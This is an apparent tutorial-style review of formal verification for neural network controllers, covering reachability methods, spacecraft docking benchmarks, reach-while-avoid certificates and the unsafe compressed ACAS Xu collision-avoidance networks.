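A crude verifier first computes the range of u, [−0.5, 0.5], and then adds it to the range of x, which gives [−1.5, 1.5]. To reach 1.5, the trolley would have to be at x = 1 and receive the command +0.5, but the command at x = 1 is −0.5. The verifier ignores the dependence of u on x at every step, so its range grows by a factor of 1.5 each time.

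| Step | True range | Range with x and u treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 4 | ±0.063 | ±5.06 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±58 |

After ten steps the bound is about 59,000 times the true value. If the track has end stops 5 m from the target, the bound rules out no position on the track from the fourth step on. Yet at the first step the ranges used for x and u, [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5], were both exact, so a more precise analysis of the controller's output could not have tightened the bound.

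### The wrapping effect

Overestimates can also build up when the verifier keeps every dependence within a step. For example, a plant might rotate every state by 45° per step, starting from the square with corners at (±1, ±1). The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. The next step rotates that box, and the new enclosure is wider by another factor of √2. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area. This growth occurs without a neural network, even though each box is the smallest upright one that contains the rotated previous box.

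This mismatch between the enclosure's shape and the true set's shape is the *wrapping effect*. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) distinguishes it from the error that comes from approximating the network.

The effect turns up in the double integrator, a standard test case for these methods. It is a frictionless cart whose motor sets an acceleration u for one second at a time. With position p and velocity v,

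p⁺ = p + v + 0.5u and v⁺ = v + u.

Suppose the controller is u = −0.5p − v. Substituting gives p⁺ = 0.75p + 0.5v and v⁺ = −0.5p. Let the cart start anywhere within 1 m of its target, moving at up to 0.5 m/s. Then p⁺ can be as large as 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 and v⁺ as large as 0.5, so the smallest box around the next states is the box we started with. A verifier that draws a new box after each step will get this same box forever. In reality, the cart is within about 2 mm of the target after ten steps from any start in the box.

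This very loose bound is still useful. No state in the box leads to a next state outside it, so the cart is within 1 m of the target at every one-second step, however long it runs. Between steps it can go slightly further, but the equations of motion show that it stays within 1.125 m from any starting state in the box. If the only obstacle is a wall at 1.2 m, this proves the cart is safe. However, the same boxes can't establish at any step whether the cart meets a requirement to get within 10 cm of the target.

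One remedy is an enclosure that fits better. Entesari and Fazlyab use polytopes, shapes with flat faces, and choose the directions of the faces at each step from the matrices in the plant and the network. Another remedy is to analyse several steps as one. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) follows the field in calling this *symbolic* reachability, and in calling analysis one step at a time *concrete* reachability. For the cart, combining two steps gives a position of 0.3125p + 0.375v, which is at most 0.5 m, while analysing them separately gives a bound of 1 m. The combined problem is larger because it contains another copy of the network for every added step.

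### Linear bound propagation

*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of how the command depends on the state, which the crude verifier ignored. It computes two linear functions of the state that bound the network's command from below and above for every state in the current set. CROWN, the best-known version, is the basis of the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier.

CROWN starts at the network's output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU that could be on or off with one of the two straight lines that enclose the ReLU's graph. To get an upper bound on the command, it uses the upper line if the ReLU's output has a positive coefficient and the lower line if the coefficient is negative. Each layer's weighted sum is already linear, so it needs no approximation. When CROWN reaches the input, the bound is a linear function of the state.

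The trolley's controller, u = −0.5x, is linear, so both bounds equal −0.5x. The verifier substitutes this into x⁺ = x + u and gets x⁺ = 0.5x, so it computes the exact range at every step.

Now suppose a network computes the same command with two ReLUs,

u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x),

for x between −r and r. The upper line for ReLU(x) is (x + r)/2. For the lower line there is a choice: Li and colleagues give it as αx, which is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. If we use the same α for both units, the substitutions show that the next position lies within ±(1 − α/2)r.

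| Slope α | Factor per step | Range after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ±1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | ±0.056 |
| 1 | 0.5 (exact) | ±0.001 |

All three ranges are valid bounds for the same controller, so a refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest bound. Plain intervals would again give ±58.

The advantage disappears if the verifier turns the two linear functions back into a plain range before applying them to the plant. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, point out that this treats both extreme commands as possible at every state, which is almost never true of real controllers.

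### Reach-SDP and Reach-LP

Two methods from 2020 and 2021 show how these differences affect results on a trained network. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) describes each ReLU by quadratic constraints. For example, if y = ReLU(z), then y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y² = zy. It also adds constraints on pairs of units. These are valid because they compare two values of the same function, whereas the faulty constraints in LipSDP-Network compared changes in those values. *Reach-SDP* then uses a semidefinite program to search for the smallest polytope or ellipsoid that contains the next states. The method applies to linear plants and represents limits on the command as two extra ReLU layers.

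Everett and colleagues replaced the semidefinite program with a linear one, which is looser but much faster to solve. Their method, Reach-LP, substitutes CROWN's linear functions into the plant's equations, then finds how far out each face of the next enclosure has to be.

They compared the methods on the double integrator. The controller was a network with two hidden layers of five ReLUs each, trained to imitate a model predictive controller, a slower controller that plans ten steps ahead every time it acts. They also ran each method with the starting set split into 16 pieces. Everett later repeated the comparison in his tutorial and added a method that analyses the network and the plant separately.

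To measure the error, they simulated many runs and drew the smallest axis-aligned box around the sampled states. The error is the area of the certified set divided by the area of this box, minus 1. An error of 206 means that the certified set has 207 times the area of the box, or is about 14 times as wide in each direction if the excess is equal in both. Simulations can miss extreme states, so these figures may somewhat exaggerate the overshoot.

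| Method | Time, 2021 paper | Error, 2021 paper | Time, tutorial | Error, tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, network and plant separate | – | – | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Reach-LP | 0.63 s | 848 | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 pieces | 9.87 s | 19.87 | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 20.31 s | 206 | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 pieces | 347.14 s | 19.35 | 670.26 s | 12 |

The first two rows show that analysing the network and plant separately saved no time and made the error about 400 times larger, because it lost the dependence between them.

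Everett and colleagues' main result was that Reach-LP with splitting was ten times less conservative than Reach-SDP without it, in half the computation time (an error of 19.87 in 9.87 seconds, compared with 206 in 20.31 seconds). When neither method used splitting, Reach-LP was about four times looser than Reach-SDP. When both did, they were almost equally tight, but Reach-SDP took 35 times as long. The bounds were therefore tighter because of splitting, which Reach-LP was fast enough to make practical. Reach-LP also scaled better to deep networks. With ten hidden layers, it took less than 0.75 seconds, while Reach-SDP took more than 800.

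The verification task required the cart to keep its position below 0.35 over five steps and finish with both position and velocity between −0.25 and 0.25. Every method in the 2021 paper proved this except Reach-LP without splitting. Reach-SDP succeeded despite an error of 206 because the controller had brought the states so close together. If that error refers to the last step, the sampled states fitted into an area of at most about 0.0012, so a set 207 times as large could still fit inside the goal, which has an area of 0.25.

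### When a small excess per step matters

Overshoot measured as a ratio can be misleading when the true set is shrinking. Suppose the true set shrinks to a fraction c of its width at each step, and the method makes every enclosure q times too wide. The certified set's width then changes by a factor of cq per step. For the trolley, c is 0.5 and the crude verifier's q is 3, so its bound grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. With q = 1.9, the bound would be about 600 times too wide after ten steps, but it would still shrink by 5% per step. It would therefore never exceed the starting range, which is enough to prove that the trolley stays on the track.

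If the true set keeps its size, the excess compounds because no shrinkage offsets it. A method that is 10% too wide at each step is 2.6 times too wide after 10 steps, 117 times after 50 and nearly 14,000 times after 100. It would look tight in a single-step test but be vacuous over a long run. An engineer therefore needs to compare her tolerance with the bound at the end of the horizon she cares about.

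### From the quadrotor to current tools

Everett and colleagues also applied Reach-LP to a four-rotor drone, modelled by its position and velocity in three dimensions. The controller had two layers of 32 units. Reach-LP took 4.89 seconds to bound 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight. It could also allow for sensor noise and disturbances, which Reach-SDP did not cover.

Faster and tighter methods have since overtaken these results. In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023), a later version of Reach-LP took 0.113 seconds for a similar quadrotor analysis. The paper's own method produced very similar sets and also works for nonlinear plants in continuous time. It tracks the edges of a box as they move, and calculates how fast each edge moves using only the commands for states on that edge. In a continuous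 version of the trolley, the command at the upper edge, x = 1, is −0.5, so the edge moves inwards. A verifier that uses the commands from the whole box has to allow for +0.5 and moves the edge outwards. On a model of a car avoiding an obstacle, using only the states on each edge gave much smaller sets, and one version took about as long as the cruder analysis.

Entesari and Fazlyab obtained tight sets for all 12 steps of the quadrotor in 214 seconds. They combined adaptive polytopes with symbolic analysis, bounding each step directly from the starting set. But their starting set was tiny, with positions within a region of 2 by 10 by 5 cm and each velocity within 0.0001 m/s of a fixed value. Its six-dimensional volume is ten million times smaller than that of the set Jafarpour and colleagues used. The result shows that the enclosures can stay close to the true reachable sets over 12 steps,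 but a real drone would rarely start with its velocity known that precisely.

The newest tools extend linear bounds to more of the loop. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between CROWN for the controller and Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval attached, for the plant. Both parts of the analysis use the Taylor model representation, so the link between state and command is preserved when the analysis moves from one part to the other. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett write the entire run as one large graph and propagate linear bounds through it, which preserves correlations across time steps. Where the bounds are too loose, their algorithm splits individual ReLUs or tightens its approximation of the plant. They report significant improvements over earlier tools,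 but they still call scalability "the central obstacle" because the best solvers can't yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomous systems.

Exact methods have a similar limit. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes exact reachable sets, but their descriptions grow with the number of ReLUs that can switch on or off during the run. That number depends on the sizes of the starting set and the network, and on the number of steps. The paper therefore also offers a version that caps complexity by keeping the most important units exact and over-approximating the rest.

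### Can computation always buy tightness?

For a fixed number of steps, more computing time can in principle tighten a loose bound by splitting the set of states into enough pieces. The trolley example shows how many pieces that can take.

We can split the starting range into N equal pieces and apply the crude method to each. The centre of each piece then moves correctly, and only its width grows, by a factor of 1.5 per step. After ten steps, each piece is 58 times as wide as it was. With 58 pieces, the overall bound stays just within ±1. Bringing it within a factor of two of the true range takes about 59,000 pieces, and each additional step triples that number. CROWN computes the exact range without splitting.

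The number of dimensions then enters as an exponent. If a plant has n coordinates that each need 58 pieces, the total is 58ⁿ:

| Coordinates | Pieces |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58 |
| 2 | 3,364 |
| 6 | 38 billion |
| 12 | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

Li and colleagues describe graphics processors that handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. At 50,000 pieces per round, a problem with six coordinates would take about 760,000 rounds, which is slow but conceivable, and one with twelve would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ rounds.

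Each disturbance adds another unknown that the verifier may have to split. A quadrotor with six state variables and a new disturbance on each variable at each of 12 steps has 78 unknowns. Cutting each unknown in half once gives 3 × 10²³ pieces.

A verifier can do much better than a uniform grid by splitting only the pieces that push the overall bound outwards. On Entesari and Fazlyab's quadrotor, Reach-LP with a uniform grid had not finished after 27 hours. With splits guided by simulations, it took 19 seconds, although its sets were looser than those from Entesari and Fazlyab's method. Everett notes that splitting works best when only a few inputs are uncertain. Entesari and Fazlyab's method also splits the starting set, and they warn that exponential growth in the worst case may restrict it in higher dimensions.

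Splitting the ReLUs instead of the starting set avoids the dependence on the number of coordinates, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs that could be either on or off. The quadrotor's 64 units, copied over 12 steps, make 768 on-off choices. For a small starting set, most of these may be settled in advance, but a larger set or a longer run leaves more of them open.

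Splitting the initial state set into 16 pieces turned Reach-LP's inconclusive result on the double integrator into a proof and added nine seconds. If those pieces formed a four-by-four grid, using four divisions per state would require 4,096 pieces for the six-state quadrotor and about 17 million for a plant with twelve states.

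## Spacecraft docking: a controller that simulates well and resists proof

In 2026, no tool in an annual verification competition could prove that a trained spacecraft docking controller obeys its required limit from every permitted start, although the controller looks safe in simulation. The problem looks only slightly harder than the double integrator. It has four state variables instead of two, and one curved limit instead of straight-line limits on position and velocity.

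In the docking task, one spacecraft, the deputy, approaches a passive one, the chief. The state consists of the deputy's position (x, y) relative to the chief, in metres, and its velocity (v, w), in metres per second. Thrusters push with forces F and G along the two axes, so the velocity changes at the rates

dv/dt = 3n²x + 2nw + F/m and dw/dt = −2nv + G/m.

The deputy's mass m is 12 kg, and n = 0.001027 radians per second is the chief's orbital rate, about one orbit every 102 minutes. The terms with n describe how orbital motion makes two nearby spacecraft drift apart or together. Over the competition's starting set, these terms contribute an acceleration of less than 0.001 m/s², while a thrust of 1 newton contributes 0.083 m/s². The deputy therefore moves almost like two double integrators, one for each axis.

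The safety requirement is a speed limit that tightens as the deputy gets closer:

√(v² + w²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(x² + y²).

The limit is 0.2 m/s at the chief and rises by about 0.2 m/s for every 100 m of distance. The controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 tanh units, trained by reinforcement learning, and it issues a new thrust command every second. It has to keep the speed within the limit for 40 seconds from any start with x and y between 70 and 106 m and v and w between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s.

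### The 2026 competition

The docking task is one of 12 benchmarks in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition between verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round of its category for neural network controllers. Each benchmark consists of a plant, one or more trained controllers, a starting set and a requirement. The four participating tools were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. They ran on the same hardware, with settings their developers had tuned for each benchmark, and returned "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". The organisers do not rank the tools, and a team can leave a benchmark out.

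The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Tools that analyse a network in isolation can handle some much larger ones. Three of the closed-loop tools model the controller as holding each command until the next update. Immrax models the command as changing continuously, so it analyses a slightly different closed loop.

Only CORA and JuliaReach have a docking result, and neither proved the requirement over the full starting set. CORA stopped without a proof after 95 seconds. Its simulated runs looked stable, but its reachable set "explodes over time", as the excess from each step carried into the next. JuliaReach's simulations also suggested that the controller was correct, but its sets were too imprecise for a proof. It proved the requirement when the developers halved the range of starting velocities to ±0.14 m/s on each axis and kept all the starting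 positions. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous round, in which five tools were tested on the same benchmarks and docking also went unsolved.

### How little headroom the speed limit leaves

The hardest starting position is the corner of the starting set nearest the chief, at (70, 70). There, the deputy is 99 m away and its speed limit is 0.2 + 0.002054 × 99, or about 0.403 m/s. Its starting speed can be as high as 0.28 × √2, or about 0.396 m/s.

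| Starting state | Speed | Limit | Headroom | Headroom as a share of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 70), full velocity range | 0.396 m/s | 0.403 m/s | 0.007 m/s | 2% |
| (106, 106), full velocity range | 0.396 m/s | 0.508 m/s | 0.112 m/s | 28% |
| (70, 70), halved velocity range | 0.198 m/s | 0.403 m/s | 0.205 m/s | 104% |

Until the controller has slowed the deputy, overestimating its speed by about 2% is enough to make the proof fail. No controller can widen this margin, because the run includes the starting state. If the loss is the speed minus the limit, the tolerance is zero and the true worst case is at least −0.007 m/s for any controller.

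The controller also has to act, because the limit falls as the deputy gets closer to the chief. With its thrusters off, a deputy heading straight for the chief from that corner would break the limit after about 11 seconds. With a push of 0.1 newtons in the direction of travel, it would break the limit within one second. If a verifier's range of possible commands at that corner includes such a push, the verifier can't rule out a violation at the first step, even if the real controller always brakes there.

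Halving the velocity range makes the headroom about 28 times larger. JuliaReach could then overestimate the speed by a factor of two and still complete the proof. The smaller set keeps every starting position and a quarter of the original volume, so the certificate is still meaningful. An engineer could use it by requiring the previous flight phase to end with the deputy moving at no more than 0.14 m/s on each axis.

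Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, which is the only nonlinear one of its kind in the competition, and call the plant and controller comparatively simple. The nonlinearity may well contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a reachable set that grows as CORA's did would eventually exceed a linear speed limit too. JuliaReach also proved the same nonlinear limit once it had more margin.

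### A harder-looking benchmark that one tool proved in 33 seconds

The competition's quadrotor has 12 state variables and strongly nonlinear dynamics. Its controller, a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, must bring the drone to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 m within five seconds. The three position coordinates and three velocities can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, while the angles and rotation rates start at zero.

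CORA proved the requirement for the full starting set in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also proved it, but took 3,466 seconds and had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove it only when each of the six ranges was 100 times narrower, running from −0.004 to 0.004. That smaller set has a trillionth of the original volume, so the proof provides no evidence about the full starting set.

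All three tools analysed the same controller on the same plant. CORA proved that the controller meets the requirement from every permitted start, so JuliaReach's result was vacuous because of its method. One possible reason is that CORA encloses states in polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries, while JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes, which have flat faces, for the network. An engineer who had only JuliaReach's result might have wrongly suspected that the controller was fragile.

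CORA is not simply the better tool, however. On one of the controllers for a double pendulum, the order was reversed:

| Tool | Quadrotor | Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Docking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proved in 33 s | Inconclusive after 6 s | Inconclusive after 95 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved in 3,466 s with 1,024 pieces | Proved in 67 s with 225 pieces | No result listed |
| JuliaReach | Proved only for ranges 100 times narrower | Proved in 825 s with 72 pieces | Proved only for half the velocity range |

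An inconclusive result from a single tool is therefore weak evidence against a controller, and trying a second tool is often worth the time. For docking, the second tool was also inconclusive, so the controller might stay within the limit from every state in the starting set, or violate it from some states that the simulations missed.

### Certificates that look one step ahead

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, approached the docking task without computing reachable sets. They trained a second neural network, V, which assigns a number to every state. They then proved that, for some fixed numbers α > β and ε > 0, V meets three conditions:

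1. V is at most β at every starting state.
2. From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, the controller's next step lowers V by at least ε.
3. V is at least α at every unsafe state.

A run therefore starts at or below β, and V falls at every step until the run reaches the goal. The run can't enter an unsafe state on the way, because V would have to rise to α. V also has a minimum value ψ, so the run must reach the goal within (β − ψ)/ε steps. A function with these properties is a *reach-while-avoid certificate*. It combines a Lyapunov function, like the pendulum's, with a *barrier function*, which separates the states a run can visit from the unsafe ones.

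Suppose the trolley that halves its distance to the target at every step starts within 1 m of the target, has end stops 5 m away and must get within 0.1 m. A simple certificate is V = |x|, with β = 1, α = 5 and ε = 0.05, because halving a distance of more than 0.1 m removes more than 0.05 m. The crude interval method could not prove that this trolley avoids the end stops beyond the third step. The certificate proves it for any number of steps, since each condition involves at most one step and no excess can build up.

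But the certificate's bound on the arrival time is loose. With ψ = 0, it allows the trolley 20 steps, while the true worst case is four. For the spacecraft, Mandal and colleagues set β to 1, ε to 10⁻⁷ and the value of V in the goal to −10, so the formula gives a bound of at least 110 million steps. At one step per second, that is about three and a half years. In their simulations, networks of similar size docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. The certificate proves that the deputy docks without breaking the speed limit, but it gives no practical information about when it will dock.

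### Training the controller and certificate together

A certificate for a trained network may be hard to find or may not exist, so Mandal and colleagues trained the controller and V together. Whenever training appeared to have succeeded, the exact verifier Marabou searched for a state that violated one of the conditions. If it found one, they added nearby states to the training data and trained again. The process ended when Marabou proved that no counterexample existed, or after 12 hours.

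They also fixed V by hand at a low value in the goal and a high value in the unsafe states, so the third condition holds automatically and the network has less to learn. For starting positions within 1 m of the chief on each axis, written [−1, 1], one of five attempts succeeded without the fixed values and all five succeeded with them. On larger squares, no attempt succeeded without the fixed values. With them, all five attempts succeeded on [−2, 2], two of five on [−3, 3] and none on [−4, 4] or [−5, 5].

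To cover a larger region, they composed several certificates, each paired with its own controller. The first pair covers starts in [−3, 3] and has the docking region as its goal. The second covers [−5, 5], but its controller only has to steer the deputy into a state where the first certificate applies, meaning the first V is at most its β. A switching rule then hands over to the first controller. Further pairs extend the region to [−7, 7], [−9, 9] and [−11, 11]. Each handover is safe because the next certificate covers every state in which it can happen.

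All five trials of the five-stage certificate succeeded, taking between just under six hours and a little over nine, counting the fastest run for each earlier stage. A single certificate could not reach even [−4, 4] in 12 hours. Each stage requires a proof over a manageable set of states, much as splitting does in reachability analysis, but each stage here has its own controller, trained to make that stage's proof possible.

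### What the docking certificate covers

Mandal and colleagues trained different, much smaller networks instead of certifying the competition's controller. The starting positions they trained on don't overlap with the competition's.

| | Competition | Mandal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | One network, two layers of 256 tanh units | Up to five networks, each with two layers of 20 ReLUs |
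| Starting distance from the chief | 99 to 150 m | Up to about 16 m |
| Starting velocity | Up to 0.28 m/s on each axis | Zero |
| Requirement | Obey the speed limit for 40 s | Obey the speed limit until docked |

They also changed the training rewards to discourage spiral paths, which are hard to verify. The starting headroom was also much larger, because a deputy at rest is at least 0.2 m/s below the speed limit.

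Marabou can't handle the curved speed limit directly, so the team replaced it with a stricter one made of straight pieces. The replacement overestimates the speed and underestimates the distance, so it marks every unsafe state as unsafe, along with some safe ones. With 8 directions it can overestimate the speed by up to 8%, with 16 by up to 2% and with 32 by up to 0.5%. At the competition's hardest corner, 16 directions would turn a speed of 0.396 m/s into 0.4037 m/s, just above the limit of 0.4033 m/s, so the starting state would count as a violation. Using 32 directions would give 0.398 m/s, which leaves most of the headroom. The curved limit is therefore an obstacle when the headroom is this small, but a finer approximation can largely remove it.

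The controllers may be part of the problem. Before training any certificates, Mandal and colleagues simulated networks of several sizes from 4,000 random starts each. Nearly all the runs docked once the layers had at least eight units. But the share of runs that obeyed the speed limit followed no clear pattern. It was 30% with two layers of 16 units, 5% with 32, 100% with 64 and 92% with 200. A controller can dock reliably and still be unsafe, in which case no valid safety proof exists.

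In a related paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), largely the same team compared three approaches to docking. The certificates guaranteed both docking and safety. The second method, k-induction, proves that if a property has held for k consecutive steps, it holds at the next. It guaranteed docking when combined with training designed to make verification easier. Reachability analysis gave no formal guarantee.

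### Later attempts

The closed-loop verifier of Akinwande and colleagues did no better on the competition's docking controller. They tested it and five other tools on a discrete-time version of the benchmarks. On docking, four of the six tools were inconclusive and two could not handle tanh networks. The quadrotor results were the same, even though CORA had verified the continuous-time version. The results don't conflict, because discretising the plant changes the closed loop, but a tool's success on one version is a poor guide to its success on the other.

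Wang and colleagues used the docking dynamics to test a new controller, which added a neural network to a standard linear one. They bounded the gain of the closed loop at 1.23, compared with 1.79 from the small-gain test. But a bound on the gain doesn't show whether the deputy obeys the speed limit, and their system didn't include the competition's network.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) come closest to a solution so far in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. They trained three new controllers that divide the state space into cells and apply a single fixed command throughout each cell. The verifier cuts its sets along the cell boundaries, so the command in each piece is known exactly and the verifier has to over-approximate only the plant's motion. When a set touches the unsafe states, the method searches for a safer command in the cells responsible, going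 back to an earlier step if necessary. It then verifies the repaired controller.

All three controllers were eventually proved to obey the speed limit until the deputy has docked. The proofs cover all of the competition's starting states and more than 850 steps instead of 40. Verification and repair took between 15 and 65 minutes per controller.

One controller needed no repair. Another had been safe in every simulated run but needed new commands in five cells, either because the simulations had missed rare failures or because the verifier had overestimated the reachable states. Only 76% of the third controller's simulated runs from the starting set had been safe, so its failed proof reflected a real problem. Its repair changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total.

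The certified controllers perform almost as well as the competition's network, with average rewards of 2.99 to 3.07 compared with 3.10. An engineer who needs a docking certificate may therefore do better to replace the controller than to wait for a tighter verifier. The repair method does not apply directly to the competition's network, whose commands vary continuously with the state. That network still has no certificate for the full starting set. Kresse and colleagues found it safe in every simulated run from their starting set, but unsafe in about 5% of runs from a wider 130-metre starting circle.

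## Aircraft collision avoidance: a failed proof that pointed to real collisions

The failed docking proofs did not show whether the controller or the verifier was at fault. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) also failed to prove a controller safe, but its method used the failed proof to find specific flights that end in a collision. The controller is a research prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

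### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu protects one aircraft, the *ownship*, from another, the *intruder*. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its designers worked out the advisories in advance with dynamic programming, which scores every advisory in every state of a discretised encounter. Even after being cut down by a factor of about 180, the table of scores takes up more than 2 gigabytes, according to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

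Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores, which cut storage by a factor of about 1,000. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's bearing and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. These are the 300-unit aircraft networks for which Katz and colleagues proved several properties exactly.

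In this literature and below, "collision" means a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

### Exact answers about the wrong quantity

Most research on these networks concerns *open-loop* properties, which relate the inputs and outputs of a single evaluation. One such property is that the network outputs a turn command whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Another, from *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), is that the network outputs "clear of conflict" for every input within a distance of 0.28 of a particular input.

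Verifiers can often check such properties exactly. But the loss that matters here is how close the aircraft come to each other, which depends on a minute or more of advisories and the motion they cause. Suppose one controller always orders a left turn when an intruder approaches, while another alternates between left and right turns every second. Both order a turn every time, but the aircraft following the second controller stays roughly on its original course and may hit the intruder.

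In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) analyzed simplified networks that order climbs and descents. They could no longer rule out collisions when they allowed for a pilot who reacts three seconds late. With the intruder just above, the network would order a descent while the pilot was still following an earlier order to climb. Once the pilot's aircraft had passed above the intruder, the network could reverse its order, and the cycle could repeat. Julian and Kochenderfer call open-loop properties "only sanity checks".

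Putting a probability on an open-loop property doesn't help much in assessing collision risk. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that a random input makes an ACAS Xu network wrongly prefer "clear of conflict". Even an exact figure would not be the probability of a collision, because the next advisory may correct a bad one, and a series of individually reasonable advisories can still lead to a collision. The probability of a collision also depends on how often each kind of encounter occurs and how pilots respond.

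### Working backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop under assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately. A collision under these conditions is strong evidence against the controller, which should handle the easiest encounters. A proof of safety under the same conditions would be weaker evidence, because it would not cover a turning intruder or a slow pilot.

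They first *quantise* the state, which means rounding it before it reaches the network. They divide the states into boxes that are initially 500 feet wide in each position coordinate, 100 ft/s wide in each speed and 1.5 degrees wide in heading. The network receives the centre of the box instead of the true state, so every state in a box gets the same advisory, which can be found by running the network once. This removes the need to bound the network's output, whatever its size or architecture.

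Next they divide up the collision states. Only relative positions matter, so they can place the intruder at the origin, flying east, at the moment of collision. The number of pieces is

4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200,

for 4 squares of ownship positions, 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 of heading, 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of encounter. In one kind the aircraft fly at the same altitude throughout, and in the other they approach each other vertically.

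For each piece, the method uses *backward reachability* to work out where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. With a fixed turn rate, one second of flight is an invertible linear map, so the method can compute the set of predecessors exactly. Some of these predecessors are impossible because the controller would have issued a different advisory there. The method runs the networks on every box that the set overlaps and keeps only the boxes where the controller issues the advisory that leads to the collision. It then goes back another second.

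If no predecessors remain, no flight of the quantised system can end in that piece. If the method works back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, it has found a path from a permitted start to a collision.

So far, the path has only been shown to exist in the quantised system, so Bak and Tran choose a state well inside the set of starting states and replay the flight with the original networks, without rounding. If the flight ends in a collision, the counterexample is real. Otherwise they halve one of the three box sizes and try again. This is a form of *counterexample-guided refinement*, since each false alarm leads to a finer analysis.

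### What each outcome proves

Unlike an ordinary failed proof, a failed proof here gives us a starting state to test. If a replay from that state ends in a collision, the verdict changes from "inconclusive" to "shown unsafe", regardless of how accurate the rounding was.

Bak and Tran prove that the refinement eventually produces either a real collision or a safety proof for the quantised system. Suppose all the starting states in some small ball receive the same sequence of advisories and end in a collision. Each second of flight is an invertible linear map, so the ball has become an ellipsoid with nonzero volume by the time of the collision. Once the pieces are small enough, one fits inside that ellipsoid. Tracing that piece back leads into the ball, and a replay from any state there ends in a collision. If only isolated starting states lead to collisions, the guarantee depends on the finite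 precision of the computer's numbers, and the search could take impractically long.

But a safety proof for the quantised system does not carry over to the original. Suppose the original network outputs a right turn at the centre of a box and a left turn in a ten-foot strip along its edge. The quantised controller never evaluates the network in the strip, so a proof about that controller doesn't rule out a collision that begins there. An engineer could bound the network's output over the whole box, but this would bring back over-approximation. She could also install the rounding step in the aircraft, so that it uses the controller that was proved safe. Bak and Tran suggest that this could be attractive for certification, although it would usually make performance slightly worse.

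### Collisions found within a minute

Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for every ownship speed from 100 to 1,200 ft/s and every intruder speed up to 1,200 ft/s, but usually found a real collision in under a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors.

In one of these flights, the ownship travels at 114 ft/s and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s. Based on the starting positions and velocities, the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if the ownship had flown on. The network commands a right turn, which brings the ownship back into the intruder's path, and 54 seconds later the aircraft are 254 feet apart. Designers often judge such systems by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without them. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

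In another flight, the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the slow ownship fails to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so that the turn can start earlier, but the range may not be the main problem. Under their assumptions, an ownship that held a strong left turn from the first alert would have stayed more than 4,000 feet from the intruder's path.

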